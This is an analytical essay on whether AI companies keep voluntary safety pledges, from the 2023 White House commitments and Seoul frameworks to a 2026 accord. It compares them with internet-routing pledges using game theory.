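Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, for example, to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and to publicly report what the models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company using what it had published by the end of 2024.

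The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, had the six highest scores. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. For example, the score on model weights is low, even though a developer that spends heavily on a model has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying it and would probably keep this promise even if no one else did. But it also has good reasons not to publish its defences. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the commitment meant little for them.

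The study also can't show what companies would have done without the commitments, because the researchers did not score companies that never signed or compare the signatories' conduct before and after. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for creating no way to monitor the promises. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing.

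The wording was also loose. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company whose models lagged behind its rivals' could sign without having to do anything for its next release.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies made more specific commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Several companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had published frameworks by the Paris summit, but others missed the deadline.

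Outsiders could fairly easily check whether a company had published a framework, and a company lost little by publishing one. The promise to hold back a model is much harder to keep, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that continue. Developers have since made such promises depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

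Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what its rivals did. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company made the change openly rather than secretly breaking the promise, but this is still the clearest example here of a company giving up a demanding promise that its rivals had not matched.

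The new condition also matters for any joint pledge. Suppose three developers are level, and each promises to pause only if it has a significant lead. None has to pause, even if all three think their models are dangerous. If each instead promised to pause as long as the other two did, its promise would depend on its rivals' conduct, and all three could coordinate a pause without falling behind.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for others to agree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that OpenAI would do the same. It isn't clear how much access either company had given evaluators by December 2026, or whether either would still consider itself bound if the other stopped.

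The example of two factories on a lake shows what a matched promise can do in a social dilemma. While both run their filters, each gains 2 a year. A factory that secretly switches its filter off gains 3 a year until the other notices and switches off its own, after which both get nothing. If the other notices after one year, the cheating factory has gained an extra 1 but loses 2 in every later year. If the other takes ten years to notice, the cheating factory has gained an extra 10, which takes five more years to lose. Matching therefore works only if each side can quickly see what the other is doing. Embedded evaluators could make that possible, but only if they are free to tell outsiders what they find.

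### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page accord with four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have its board oversee the process. Trump called this "self-policing".

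After a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

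The timetable makes the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since outsiders can see whether a company names an auditor on time. They may not be able to tell whether the auditor is any good. Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells audits of this kind, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the worry is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid a strict one. The six companies signed at the same time, so none had to go first, but a developer outside the accord can still gain by skipping the checks.

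The government could add a legal penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That would make the promise binding, much as Virginia's law on duelling did for office-holders.

### Do pledges hold without policing only in coordination games?

The table lists the conditions under which firms made each promise. The classifications in the second column are judgements, because nobody has measured what each firm gains or loses.

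| Promise | Kind of game | Conditional on others? | Who could check? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANRS: record routes | Close to a coordination game | No | Anyone | More exposure to hijacks |
| MANRS: check customers' routes | Mostly a social dilemma | No | Researchers, in part | A private report, and in theory suspension |
| MANRS: block forged addresses | Social dilemma | No | Someone testing from inside the network | Almost nothing, unless a public list names the network |
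| Secure by Design | Mostly a social dilemma | No | Customers, for the visible goals | Perhaps some reputation |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly a social dilemma | No | Outsiders, if the company publishes enough | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Probably a social dilemma | Not as signed | Anyone for the frameworks, mainly the company for the limits | Criticism |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Probably a social dilemma | Only after February 2026 | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism |
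| Embedded evaluators | Probably a social dilemma | OpenAI promised to match Anthropic | The evaluators | Criticism, and perhaps the other company's withdrawal |
| White House accord, 2026 | Probably a social dilemma | No, but six companies signed together | Auditors whom the companies hire | Criticism, unless the accord becomes law |

The word "probably" is needed because developers' incentives are disputed. If every developer would rather slow down together than race alone, a joint promise to slow down would be a coordination game. If any of them would prefer to race while the others hold back, the promise would need enforcement. Developers' public statements can't settle the dispute, because a developer that planned to race would also have a reason to call for everyone to slow down.

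On the whole, the record favours the prediction. MANRS members did best on the promise that served their own interests and no better than outsiders on the one that served only others. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause while its rivals were free to continue. But more than two thirds of the MANRS members that carried customers' routes passed on no faulty ones, which a strict version of the prediction can't explain, because other networks gained most from the checks and nobody punished members that failed. Professional pride may have helped, as may fear of regulation, since US regulators opened an inquiry into routing security in 2022.

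These cases also offer little evidence for the other half of the prediction, that pledges hold in coordination games. Route records are the only case close to a coordination game, and so many non-members adopted them that operators might have done so without a pledge. Nearly all the other cases are social dilemmas, and the most recent promises by AI developers are too new to judge. A few cases from two or three related industries, not chosen at random, cannot prove or disprove the prediction.
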